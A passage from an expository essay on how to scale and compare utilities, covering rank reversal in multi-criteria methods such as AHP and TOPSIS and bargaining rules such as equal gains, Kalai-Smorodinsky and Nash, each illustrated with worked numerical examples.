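Wei Dai raised a further problem in a comment on Armstrong's proposal. The value at stake on total utilitarianism depends on how many lives the universe can support, which is uncertain. Suppose full control over a choice is worth 1,000 on the total view if the universe is large, which has a probability of 1 per cent, and 1 if it is small. On a rival theory, control is worth 1 either way. The total view's expected gain is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99, and dividing by this makes the two theories' expected gains equal. But once someone learns the universe's size, the total view has 91 times as much at stake as the rival if the universe is large and about an eleventh as much if it is small. Someone with equal credence in both theories would then give nearly all their effort to the total view in the first case and to the rival in the second.

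Other broad rules have the same effect. If the theories' standard deviations are proportional to these gains, variance normalization gives the total view 10 times the rival's stakes in a large universe and one hundredth of the rival's stakes in a small one.

The shift may not be a mistake. Before anyone knew the size of the universe, advocates of the total view would have traded influence in a small universe for more influence in a large one, and advocates of the rival theory would have agreed because a large universe was unlikely. But a person who learns that the universe is small must almost ignore the total view, even though they still find it as credible as its rival.

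Armstrong's tentative answer was to scale the theories separately for each possible size of the universe, which would give them equal stakes whatever the person learned. He saw that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones, but he didn't find an obvious improvement. Separate scales also have the fault of narrow normalization. Under total utilitarianism, a choice in the large universe matters a thousand times as much as one in the small universe, but someone preparing for both before knowing the size would have to treat them as equally important.

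## Rank reversal in multi-criteria decisions

Management scientists face the same dependence on the list of options when they help people choose between houses, cars or job applicants on several criteria. The criteria take the place of people. Price comes in euros and boot space in litres, so the usual method rescales each criterion, multiplies it by a weight for its importance, and adds:

total(x) = w₁s₁(x)/D₁ + w₂s₂(x)/D₂ + …

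Here s₁(x) is option x's score on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight and D₁ is a divisor, such as the range or the standard deviation of the scores. If the divisors are calculated from the scores of the options on the list, they change when the list does. Rank reversal occurs when adding or removing an option that does not win changes the order of the others.

### A useless option that changes the winner

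Suppose X scores 9 on one criterion and 4 on another, Y scores 5.4 and 7, and Z scores 1 on both. The criteria have equal weight, and we scale each score by subtracting the lowest score on that criterion and dividing by the range. The ranges are 8 and 6, so X gets 8/8 + 3/6 = 1.50 and Y gets 4.4/8 + 6/6 = 1.55. Now add W, which scores 1 and 0 and is no better than any other option on either criterion. The range of the second criterion grows to 7. X's total rises to 8/8 + 4/7, or about 1.57, while Y's stays at 1.55, so X now ranks above Y.

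X leads Y by 3.6 on the first criterion and trails by 3 on the second. X wins if 3.6/D₁ is more than 3/D₂, or equivalently if D₂/D₁ is above 0.833.

| Options | D₂/D₁, ranges | Winner | D₂/D₁, standard deviations | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.750 | Y | 0.749 | Y |
| X, Y, Z, W | 0.875 | X | 0.817 | Y |
| X, Y, Z and two copies of W | 0.875 | X | 0.841 | X |

With z-scores, adding one W leaves Y ahead, but adding two copies of W puts X ahead. Under either rule, anyone who wants X to win and can add options to the list can easily arrange it.

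### The analytic hierarchy process

The best-known dispute about rank reversal concerns the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed for decisions without ready-made scores. For each criterion, the decision-maker compares the options in pairs and judges how many times better one is than the other. AHP converts these ratios into a share for each option, and the shares on each criterion add up to 1. An option's total is the weighted average of its shares. AHP therefore divides each score by the sum of the scores on that criterion, much as Sen's system does, except that AHP does not first set the worst option to 0.

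In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding a copy of the best option could make it lose to an option it had beaten. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, gives an everyday version. Someone rates summer activities by enjoyment and by benefit to the heart, and tennis comes out ahead of golf. They then consider hiking, which they rate exactly like tennis, and AHP may now recommend golf. This happens, for example, if tennis is four times as healthy as golf, golf is three times as enjoyable as tennis, and the criteria have equal weight:

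| | Health | Enjoyment | Total | Health, with hiking | Enjoyment, with hiking | Total, with hiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 4/5 | 1/4 | 0.525 | 4/9 | 1/5 | 0.322 |
| Golf | 1/5 | 3/4 | 0.475 | 1/9 | 3/5 | 0.356 |
| Hiking | | | | 4/9 | 1/5 | 0.322 |

Adding hiking raises the divisor for health from 5 to 9, but the divisor for enjoyment only from 4 to 5. Health therefore counts for less relative to enjoyment than before, although its official weight is still one half.

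A new option can change the ranking even if it isn't a copy of an existing one. In another of Schoner's examples, A and B tie because each is three times as good as the other on one of two equally important criteria. Option C is worse than B on the criterion where B beats A, and no better than B on the other. Adding C puts A ahead of B, with scores of 23/60 and 21/60.

Belton and Gear proposed dividing the scores on each criterion by the best score instead of by their sum, so that adding a copy of an option doesn't change how the others rank. Saaty and Luis Vargas replied that this method can produce reversals too. Under the new rule, tennis beats golf by 0.67 to 0.63. If we add swimming, and it is twice as healthy as tennis and a tenth as enjoyable as golf, then golf comes first with 0.56, followed by swimming with 0.55 and tennis with 0.42.

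### When a new option is a reason to change the ranking

Saaty defended reversals as a feature of good decisions. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, he argues that people with enough experience to have standards can rate options one at a time, so a new option has no effect on the old ones. People without standards can only compare the options at hand, and a new one may change the order. Schoner objects that AHP allows both procedures for the same decision. If an admissions committee compares applicants with one another, the second day's applications may change the ranking of the first day's, but they can't if the committee rates each applicant against a standard. Some applicants' places would then depend on which of the two approved techniques the committee used.

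Saaty takes an example from Corbin and Marley in which a woman is choosing between two hats in a small town's only hat shop. She prefers hat A until the shop assistant finds a copy of it, then buys hat B to avoid meeting someone in the same hat. Saaty gives style a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6. At first A is three times as stylish as B and equally rare, so A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. Once A has a copy, he counts B as six times as rare as A, and B scores about 0.51 to A's 0.25.

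Her change of mind is reasonable, but it comes from the new judgement about rareness. If she still thought the hats equally rare, A would stay ahead by 0.37 to 0.26, even after AHP rescaled all the shares. A method with a fixed scale for rareness could also recommend B.

The rank reversal in Saaty's shopping calculation depends on rescaling. Product A has five times the quality of product B, but B's price is three times as attractive, and A wins by 0.54 to 0.46. Adding C, which matches A's quality at a less attractive price, puts B ahead of A by 0.38 to 0.34. Saaty says this happens because C makes A look overpriced. But C is more expensive than A, and in his own marketing example the opposite happens, with shoppers who prefer a $150 product to a $300 one switching to the $300 product when a similar one at $1,000 appears. In the calculation, A falls behind B because C greatly increases the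 total for quality but hardly increases the total for price.

Even an accurate model of how shoppers choose would not show that they choose well. Schoner makes this point about Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments, in which people's choices changed with the wording of a problem. Tversky presented such results as a warning about intuition, not as an example to follow.

Schoner considers a reversal justified if the new option provides information that changes a comparison between the old options or suggests a new criterion. He gives an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a diner orders steak because he doubts that the chef can cook salmon well. When the waiter mentions frogs' legs, the diner infers that the chef is skilled and switches to salmon. He would still want salmon if the frogs' legs ran out. Schoner thinks that justified reversals persist in this way when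 the new option is removed, but the hats are an exception, since the woman could sensibly return to A if the copy turned out to be damaged. In both cases, someone has changed a judgement about the old options. W gives nobody a reason to reconsider X or Y, so the reversal it causes is an error.

*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that rank reversal is undesirable but does not by itself invalidate the AHP, and that users must work out which situations suit the method.

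### Weights that belong to a scale

The error may be keeping the old weights after rescaling. Schoner argues that what AHP calls the importance of a criterion is a scale factor that converts its scores to common units. In the example with X and Y, equal weights at first meant that going from 1 to 7 on the second criterion was worth as much as going from 1 to 9 on the first. After W extends the second criterion down to 0, equal weights mean that going from 0 to 7 is worth that much instead. Someone whose preferences have not changed should therefore multiply the second weight by 7/6. Y then beats X by 1.72 to 1.67, which restores its original lead of 0.05.

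Schoner tests this idea on houses whose values are already in common units:

| House | Location | Size | Condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 8 | 30 |

A and B together total 24 for location, 15 for size and 6 for condition. With weights in those proportions, AHP correctly makes A worth twice as much as B. If the weights stay the same when C is added, AHP makes A worth only about 1.5 times as much as B and ranks it above C, which has the same true value as A. Setting the weights in proportion to the new totals of 44, 17 and 14 corrects both mistakes. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) likewise avoids reversals by linking the weights to the normalization.

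This remedy requires someone who can compare the value of a house's location with the value of its size, as a buyer often can. When the criteria are different people's utilities, it requires someone who can compare Ann's gain with Ben's, but the normalization was supposed to provide that comparison.

### Distances from an ideal option

TOPSIS, a method that Hwang and Yoon published in 1981, ranks options by their distance from two imaginary ones. The ideal option combines the best available score on every criterion, and the anti-ideal combines the worst. Let d⁺ be an option's straight-line distance from the ideal after rescaling and weighting, and d⁻ its distance from the anti-ideal. The option with the highest closeness wins:

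closeness = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)

A newcomer can affect this ranking by changing the divisors or by moving either imaginary option. Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026), in *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, study four fighter aircraft with three equally weighted criteria, dividing each score by the best on its criterion. The last column below adds a fifth aircraft that scores 1.5, 1,500 and 18,000, and so is no better than any of the others on any criterion:

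| Aircraft | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Closeness | Closeness with the fifth aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.0 | 1,500 | 20,000 | 0.203 | 0.311 |
| A2 | 2.5 | 2,700 | 18,000 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| A3 | 1.8 | 2,000 | 21,000 | 0.380 | 0.408 |
| A4 | 2.2 | 1,800 | 20,000 | 0.378 | 0.469 |

A4 overtakes A3 because the added alternative lowers the worst score on the first criterion, where A3 had scored lowest. Both aircraft are now further from the anti-ideal, but A4's distance increases more.

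Shih and colleagues use a strong newcomer instead. They raise its score on the second criterion and report that A3 and A4 swap places once that score exceeds the previous best by about 20 per cent. The newcomer itself ranks first by then, so a losing option does not cause this reversal. They find that a newcomer with a record score on one criterion can reverse a pair only if the higher-ranked option in the pair also scores higher on that criterion, and that the risk of reversal is greatest when the two are nearly level.

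According to the review by Shih and colleagues, Zanakis and colleagues tested eight methods on simulated data. The weighted sum and the weighted product did best, ahead of TOPSIS, four versions of AHP and ELECTRE. Senouci and colleagues simulated a phone choosing among seven networks on five criteria, and two of their four linear normalizations produced no reversals. It's unclear how far such results generalize. The weighted sum did well in the first study, but it is also the method under which the ranking of X and Y depended on W.

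A more secure advantage of the weighted product is that changing a criterion's divisor does not change the ranking. The method raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a new divisor changes every option's total by the same factor. But multiplication requires a meaningful zero. Prices have one, whereas the zero of a utility function is arbitrary unless something else supplies a baseline.

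### What a standardization can equalize

Perhaps a better statistic than the range or the standard deviation would avoid reversals. D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci (2017), in *How to standardize (if you must)*, provide the means to rule this out. They consider functions that convert a raw score into a standardized one using summary statistics of the list it belongs to, and impose four conditions:

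- After conversion, every list has the same values of the chosen statistics, such as a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- If two lists already agree on those statistics, a higher raw score gets a higher standardized score, whichever list it comes from.
- A list that already has the standard values stays as it is.
- Within a list, a larger gap between raw scores becomes a larger gap between standardized scores, and equal gaps stay equal.

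The theorem covers two kinds of statistic. Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to a location statistic, such as the mean or the maximum, and leaves a dispersion statistic, such as the range, unchanged. Both must also scale up with the scores. At most two statistics can then meet the conditions, provided neither is redundant. If there are two, and the dispersion statistic g doubles when the scores double, the conversion has the form

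standardized score = c + k(u − f)/g

where u is the raw score, f is a location statistic, and c and k are constants. The last condition forces the conversion to follow a straight line, which has only a slope and a height to adjust. One can equalize means and standard deviations, or minima and maxima, but not means, standard deviations and minima together.

All six scaling rules from the earlier sections fit this formula, so the conditions don't favour variance over range. The formula also implies that, under any such rule, adding options sometimes changes the divisor g. If it never did, any two lists would have the same divisor as their combined list, so all lists would share one divisor. That is impossible, because doubling every score must double g. When g changes, the ranking of two options with close totals can reverse.

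The same dependence affects research on schools. Penney (2017), in *A self-reference problem in test score normalization*, shows that converting test results to z-scores can radically change statistical estimates when samples differ in composition. A course that raises marks by 5 points has an effect of half a standard deviation in a mixed school where the standard deviation is 10, but one standard deviation in a selective school where it is 5.

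### Bounds from outside the list

A stable scale has to be set independently of the options on the list. Del Sorbo's *Step 4* (2019), from a European Commission training course on scoreboards, includes distance to a reference among its six kinds of normalization. *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, by Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, presents a method based on this idea. The user sets a lower and an upper bound for each criterion in advance, and the method measures how far an option is from the better bound, as a fraction of the distance between the two. The option with the smallest weighted average distance ranks first. This gives the same order as range normalization with the chosen bounds in place of the list's extremes. Each option's result depends only on its own scores, so adding new options within the bounds cannot cause a reversal.

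TOPSIS needs a similar repair. *On rank reversal and TOPSIS method* (García-Cascales and Lamata, 2012) proposes changes to the algorithm that build on Kong's idea of adding fictitious extreme options. Shih and colleagues conclude that only holding both the ideal and the anti-ideal constant prevents reversal completely. The divisors must also stay constant, since otherwise a record score would rescale the other options' scores.

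The drawback is that somebody has to choose the bounds, and the choice can change which option wins. With bounds of 0 and 10 on both criteria, X beats Y by 1.30 to 1.24, with or without W. If the second criterion runs from 0 to 8 instead, Y wins by 1.415 to 1.40. Dezert and colleagues know of no general rule for setting bounds. They suggest asking experts and then checking how much the result depends on their answers.

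The check matters in their own example, which compares four cars on price, fuel consumption, emissions, tank size and boot space, with prices bounded at €14,000 and €16,000. The Toyota Yaris comes first and the Opel Corsa last, just behind the Suzuki Swift. Bounds of €13,000 and €17,000 would halve the effect of a given price difference and move the Corsa ahead of the Swift. If a €12,000 car were added, the distance formula would rate its price as badly as €16,000, because both are €2,000 from the ideal of €14,000. The user would then have to widen the bounds and risk a reversal after all.

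COMET is another method free of reversals. It asks experts to judge invented options that combine fixed values of the criteria, then uses their answers to derive rules for evaluating real options. Shih and colleagues point out that the number of invented options can grow rapidly. For example, three values on each of five criteria give 243 options.

Using outside bounds instead of the list's own extremes also preserves information about how much is at stake. The four cars' prices differ by only €490. Range normalization over the list would treat that difference as the full scale, whereas the bounds of €14,000 and €16,000 treat it as about a quarter of the scale. Price then has less influence on this choice, as it should when all the cars cost nearly the same. Broad normalization does the same for people and moral theories, but gives up equal influence within each choice. Experts can say what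 small cars usually cost, but it is much less clear who could set the bounds of Ann's utility, or why the distance between them should count for as much as the distance between Ben's.

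## Equal-gains rules and the scale they presuppose

The utility a person would get if the group failed to agree is a lower bound that no expert has to choose. The disagreement point is the list of these utilities, one for each person. The equal-gains rule, also called the egalitarian solution, measures each person's gain from the disagreement point and chooses the best feasible outcome at which all the gains are equal.

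*Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai 2007) gives an example of three towns that need to purify their water. Separate plants would cost $20 million, $30 million and $50 million, while one plant for all three would cost $80 million. Sharing saves $20 million, so under equal gains each town pays about $6.67 million less than it would alone. The towns could also agree to divide any savings in the ratio 2 : 3 : 5, which here gives them $4 million, $6 million and $10 million. A rule that applies the same ratio of gains to every problem is called proportional, and the equal-gains rule is the one with ratio 1 : 1 : 1.

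The towns can compare their gains because they measure all of them in dollars. When the gains are in utility, the disagreement point sets the zero of each person's scale but not its unit.

### Changing one person's units

Suppose Jill and Karl are planning a joint project, and both get 0 if they can't agree. If Jill's utility is x, the most that Karl can get is

y = 100 − x²

so Jill can get at most 10 and Karl at most 100. Equal gains require x = 100 − x², which gives both of them (√401 − 1)/2, or about 9.51. The plain sum x + 100 − x² is largest at x = 0.5, where Karl gets 99.75.

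Dividing Karl's utilities by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, but the limit becomes y = 10 − x²/10 and the gains are now equal at x = 6.18. The table converts his results back to the original units:

| Rule | Jill | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Plain sum | 0.5 | 99.75 |
| Equal gains, after dividing Karl's units by ten | 6.18 | 61.8 |
| Plain sum, after dividing Karl's units by ten | 5 | 75 |

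Equal gains therefore depend on the scale just as much as the sum does. The outcome with 6.18 for Jill is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which makes people's gains proportional to their ideal gains. A person's ideal gain is the most they could gain without anyone else falling below the disagreement point. Jill's is 10 and Karl's is 100, so Karl must gain ten times as much as Jill. Dividing his units by ten makes the two ideal gains equal, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution amounts to equal gains after range normalization, with the disagreement point in place of each person's worst option. It is scale-free, because a change in someone's units changes their gain and their ideal gain by the same factor. (So is the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the gains.)

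Rules that divide gains in fixed unequal proportions still face the problem of units. *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions* (Samet 1985) shows that such a rule is the equal-gains rule on a different scale, so choosing a ratio means choosing scale factors. For instance, always giving Karl ten times Jill's gain is the same as dividing his utilities by ten and then equalizing the gains.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks why anyone would equate numbers that have no common meaning. The equal-gains rule makes more sense when utility stands for something comparable, such as willingness to pay. Even then, another way to treat people equally is to have everyone fall short of their best outcome by the same amount. In the original units, this gives Jill 2.70 and Karl 92.70, each 7.30 below their maximum.

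A comparable scale also makes people's shares depend on how strongly they feel. Suppose Jill and Karl value cake equally and in proportion to its size. An equal-gains rule then gives them half each. If Karl comes to value cake twice as much, his share falls to a third, while maximizing the plain sum would give him the whole cake. A scale-free rule still gives each of them half. Rachmilevitch suggests this can be seen as a principle of justice, since Jill's share doesn't depend on how intensely Karl wants his.

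### Why monotonicity fixes the proportions

*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai 1977) gives the best-known argument for a constant ratio. Its main premise, monotonicity, is that nobody should end up worse off when new outcomes become possible and the disagreement point stays the same.

Suppose Jill and Karl can at first gain up to 10 each, at no cost to each other. A new machine then makes available every outcome for which 4x + y is at most 60. All the old outcomes are still possible, since 4 × 10 + 10 is only 50. The last column below shows what happens if they settle the original problem first and then treat that agreement as the disagreement point for the larger one:

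| Rule | Before the machine (Jill, Karl) | With the machine | Settled in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 10, 10 | 12, 12 | 12, 12 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 10, 10 | 7.5, 30 | 11.25, 15 |
| Plain sum | 10, 10 | 0, 60 | 10, 20 |

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or the plain sum, Jill has a reason to block the machine. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution meets only a weaker condition. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains informally that if one person's possible utilities stay the same, but the other can now get more at each of those levels, the person who can get more should not lose. This protects Karl when his opportunities improve, but it doesn't protect Jill from losing as a result.

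Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, lists the axioms from which Kalai and Alvin Roth derived proportional rules. With the disagreement point at zero, four of them are enough for the argument here:

- **Weak Pareto optimality.** No feasible outcome is better for everyone than the chosen one.
- **Homogeneity.** Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number multiplies the outcome by that number.
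- **Strong individual rationality.** Everyone gains something.
- **Monotonicity.** Enlarging the feasible set makes nobody worse off.

The proof starts with the simplest problem, in which Jill and Karl can divide one unit of utility however they like. Suppose the rule gives Jill 0.4 and Karl 0.6. By homogeneity, when they have t units to divide, it gives Jill 0.4t and Karl 0.6t.

Take any other problem in which lotteries between feasible outcomes are also feasible, people can always give up utility, and on the frontier neither person can gain unless the other loses. Let P be the furthest feasible outcome with gains in the ratio 0.4 to 0.6, and choose t so that P is the point (0.4t, 0.6t). Draw a four-sided region with corners at zero, at P, and on each axis slightly further out than P's value on that axis. If the corners on the axes are close enough to P's values, the region fits inside both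 the new problem and the problem of dividing t units.

Because the region lies inside the problem of dividing t units, monotonicity implies that neither person gets more from the region than they get at P. Every other point that meets this condition lies below the region's frontier, where both could gain, so the rule must choose P from the region. The region also lies inside the new problem, so both people must get at least as much there as at P. But P is on the frontier, so neither can get more unless the other gets less. The rule must therefore choose P, with the same ratio of gains as before. (If part of the frontier is flat, one can squeeze the problem between slightly smaller and larger ones without flat parts.)

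Kalai also proposed a condition called step-by-step negotiation, which requires that settling a smaller problem first not change the final result. The equal-gains rule meets it, as the table's last column shows. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Jill would want to settle before the machine arrived and Karl would want to wait. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, derives proportional rules from the similar idea that people who don't yet know whether the larger set will be available should be able to improve everyone's fallback without affecting the eventual agreement. Under equal gains, Jill and Karl can sign an interim contract that guarantees each of them 5. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the same contract would cut Karl's eventual utility with the machine from 30 to 22.5, so he would refuse to sign.

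These arguments show that the ratio must be constant but do not determine its value, much as Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the scale factors. A further axiom, symmetry, makes the ratio 1:1. It requires equal gains whenever swapping the two people's utilities leaves the feasible set unchanged. But whether a set is symmetric depends on the units. Dividing one unit of utility between two people is a symmetric problem, but it stops being symmetric if we measure Karl's utility in tenths of a unit. Symmetry therefore justifies equal gains only if the units are already comparable.

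### Luke, Matthew and Braithwaite's unit

Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, tried to find comparable units in the bargaining problem itself. Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in adjoining flats and disturb each other when they play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their utilities, scaled from each man's worst evening to his best:

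| Evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Both men would benefit from taking turns, but they must decide how many evenings each gets. Braithwaite built on a scheme by Howard Raiffa for people whose utilities are comparable, in which each person threatens to do whatever gives him the greatest advantage over the other. The two then move together to the best outcome that preserves the difference between their utilities under the threats. Here both men threaten to play, so the disagreement point is an evening with both playing at once.

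Braithwaite's unit depends on two strategies for each man, in both of which he chooses at random between playing and staying silent. His prudential strategy guarantees him as much as possible, and his counter-prudential strategy limits his neighbour to as little as possible. Braithwaite assumes that each man would gain equally by switching from his prudential to his counter-prudential strategy while the other stays with his prudential one.

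| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing, prudential strategy | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Chance of playing, counter-prudential strategy | 9/10 | 5/8 |
| Utility before the switch | 0.375 | 0.200 |
| Utility after the switch | 0.743 | 0.507 |
| Gain | 0.368 | 0.307 |

For the gains to be equal, Luke's utilities must be multiplied by 0.307/0.368, which is exactly 5/6 before rounding.

Now let s be the share of evenings on which Luke plays alone, with Matthew playing alone on the rest. Luke's utility is 1/2 + s/2 and Matthew's is 1 − 7s/9. Measured from an evening of noise, their gains are equal when

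(5/6)(1/2 + s/2) = 8/9 − 7s/9

which gives s = 17/43. Luke therefore gets 17 evenings for every 26 of Matthew's. Without the factor of 5/6 he would get only 7 for every 16.

Matthew gets more evenings partly because noise is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* calls this a threat advantage, since Matthew has less to lose if they fail to agree.

In his review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Patrick Suppes (1958) welcomed Braithwaite's use of mathematics in ethics but not his defence of the unit. Braithwaite had argued that the logic of such situations matches the geometry of a parabola, and that the parabola's symmetry supports his unit. Suppes doubted that Braithwaite's two bachelors would accept or reject an arbitrator's advice because of geometry. He thought that a proposed natural unit deserves great scepticism unless it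 follows from simple principles that don't just assume it.

Braithwaite's assumption can be restated without a parabola by comparing equal turns with a coin toss each evening that decides whether both men play or neither does. Taking turns raises Luke's average utility from 1/12 to 3/4, a gain of 2/3, and Matthew's from 1/18 to 11/18, a gain of 5/9. The ratio is again 5/6, and algebraically the two comparisons always agree in cases like this one. Braithwaite's unit is therefore equivalent to assuming that both men benefit equally from taking turns. This assumption is easier to put to the bachelors, but it doesn't meet Suppes's demand, because it still assumes the unit.

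Braithwaite has in effect found another normalization, and like the earlier ones it gives no evidence about how strongly the men feel. It is collective in Armstrong's sense, because the strategies that determine Luke's gain depend on Matthew's preferences as well as Luke's.

### Reciprocity and the smallest gain

Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extend equal gains to groups in which smaller coalitions can also cooperate, and describe the idea as equal compensation for cooperation. This principle is reasonable when nobody can produce the benefit alone and everyone's consent is equally necessary. Neither Jill nor Karl gets anything without the other, so neither has an obvious claim to more of the gain. The rule is also monotonic, so nobody has a reason to hide or obstruct an opportunity that would benefit the group.

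Equal gains also protect whoever would benefit least. If people can always give up utility, the equal-gains rule makes the smallest gain as large as possible. (Some methods of training AI systems on many people's preferences have a similar aim.) When exact equality isn't possible, one can compare the lowest utilities first, then the next lowest, and so on. Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, has an example that can be read as five colleagues choosing one of six radio programmes for their office. Their utilities are 10, 6, 6, 5 and 3 if they like the programme and 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0 if they don't. The highest total utility, 18, comes from a programme that the first and second colleagues like. Comparing the lowest utilities first instead selects one that the second, third and fifth like, with a total of 16. The two lowest utilities are 0 and 1 under both programmes, but the third lowest is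 3 rather than 1 under the second.

Strict equality can be wasteful. Suppose Jill can gain at most 10, and Karl could gain 20 without reducing her gain. The equal-gains rule gives each of them 10. Amending the rule to raise Karl to 20 once Jill reaches her limit removes the waste but breaks monotonicity. If an outcome with 14 for Jill and 10 for Karl becomes available, along with lotteries between it and the old agreement, the amended rule gives each of them about 12.9, so Karl loses more than 7.

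### Losses in total and unfair baselines

A more common objection is that equalizing gains reduces the total too much. In the original example, moving from the greatest sum to equal gains raises Jill's utility by 9 and lowers Karl's by 90. If the units are comparable, this is a very large loss for the sake of equality. But if Karl's units are divided by ten, which makes the two ranges equal, equal gains give a total of 12.36, only about 1 per cent below the maximum of 12.5. The objection therefore depends on a common scale just as much as the rule does.

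The rule is also only as fair as its baseline. If Karl could get 50 without an agreement and Jill would still get nothing, equal gains would give him 56.6 and her 6.6. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* makes this sensitivity one of the conditions that single out the rule, requiring that a person's payoff rise when their own disagreement payoff does. That seems fair if Karl's fallback comes from his own work, but not if he stole it or can get it only by harming Jill. The rule protects the person who gains least, who may not be the person who has least. It also leaves existing inequality as it is, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility doesn't narrow the gap between them.

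The case of Luke and Matthew shows how much can depend on the baseline. If silence is the starting point instead of noise, Luke begins at 1/6 and Matthew at 0. Equal gains then require

(5/6)(1/3 + s/2) = 1 − 7s/9

which gives s = 26/43. The split is exactly reversed, with 26 evenings for Luke and 17 for Matthew. Braithwaite's unit is the same in both calculations, so even if the men accepted it, they would still have to decide whether an evening without an agreement should count as noisy or quiet.

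## Choosing the scale at which equal gains and the greatest total coincide

Braithwaite first looked for comparable units and then applied a rule of fair division. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, lets the outcome determine the units. He accepts an outcome only if some set of scale factors makes it both equitable and efficient. For two people, this means their scaled gains are equal and the scaled total is as large as possible.

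Jill and Karl's project, with its frontier y = 100 − x², has exactly one such outcome. The table shows what Jill gets, in her original units, if we multiply her utilities by a scale factor and leave Karl's alone:

| Jill's scale factor | Equal gains | Greatest total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.51 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6.18 | 5 |
| 11.55 | 5.77 | 5.77 |
| 20 | 4.14 | 10 |

Multiplying Jill's utility by a larger factor gives her more when the rule is to maximize the total, because her gains count for more, but less when the rule is to equalize gains, because a smaller gain is enough to match Karl's. The two rules agree when the factor is 11.55, where Jill gets 5.77 and Karl gets 66.7.

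### The product of the gains

This outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It maximizes the product of people's gains over the disagreement point. For Jill and Karl the product is x(100 − x²), which is largest when 100 − 3x² = 0, so x = 5.77.

The same thing happens on any smooth frontier y = f(x) that slopes down and bends outwards. Let a be Jill's scale factor, and measure gains from zero. Equal gains require ax = f(x), so a = f(x)/x. The total ax + f(x) is largest where its derivative is zero, so a = −f′(x). Both conditions hold only if

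f(x) + x f′(x) = 0

The left-hand side is the derivative of x f(x), the product of the gains. This derivative falls as x rises, so it equals zero at only one point, where the product is largest. In the example, f(x)/x is 66.7/5.77 and −f′(x) is 2 × 5.77, and both equal 11.55.

*The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* (Rachmilevitch 2014) describes how Shapley arrived at this scale. If people could transfer utility to each other at the rate the scale factors set, they would maximize the total and share it equally. With a factor of 10, the greatest total is 125, with 50 for Jill and 75 for Karl, so Karl would have to transfer 12.5 to Jill. No such transfer is possible, and no feasible outcome gives them 62.5 each. With a factor of 11.55, the greatest total already gives each of them 66.7, so neither needs to transfer anything.

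Like Braithwaite's unit, this scale is collective, but it also depends on the disagreement point. If Karl could get 50 without an agreement, Jill's factor would fall from 11.55 to 8.16 and her utility from 5.77 to 4.08, even though neither person's preferences had changed. New opportunities can also change the scale. Once the machine is available, the Nash solution, like the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives Jill 7.5 and Karl 30, so Jill again loses 2.5.

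The factor of 11.55 is the rate at which the two people can exchange utility through the project at the chosen outcome, so it is hard to read it as a measure of how strongly Jill feels. In the 1988 reprint of *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, Shapley calls interpersonal comparison a "derivative concept" that is implicit in the solution, and he does not claim to have measured feelings beforehand.

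*Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations* (Scafuri and Yannelis, 1984) casts doubt even on this modest reading. It examines Shapley's extension of the method to larger groups, in which a person's fair share of the scaled total is their average contribution to the coalitions they might join. In the paper's example, two people have identical preferences and own nothing, yet one set of scale factors that meets Shapley's conditions gives one of them a positive share and the other nothing. If the factors were real comparisons of utility, identical people should have identical factors. The Nash solution itself, however, treats identical people equally.

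### Garrabrant's version for many people

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant 2022) reaches the same scale by imagining someone who has forgotten who they are. As a utilitarian, this person maximizes average utility over everyone they might be, which requires a probability of being each person and a scale factor for each person's utility. As an egalitarian, they maximize the utility of whoever is worst off, which requires a zero point and a scale factor for each person's utility. Either approach can give very bad results if the scale is wrong. The utilitarian gives Cookie Monster nearly everything if he gets an enormous utility from each cookie, and the egalitarian devotes nearly everything to Oscar the Grouch if he can never get more than a minuscule utility.

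Garrabrant thinks we understand the probabilities and the zero points better than the scale factors. He takes the first two as given, assumes that everyone can gain at once and that lotteries are available, and proves that some scale makes the two approaches agree.

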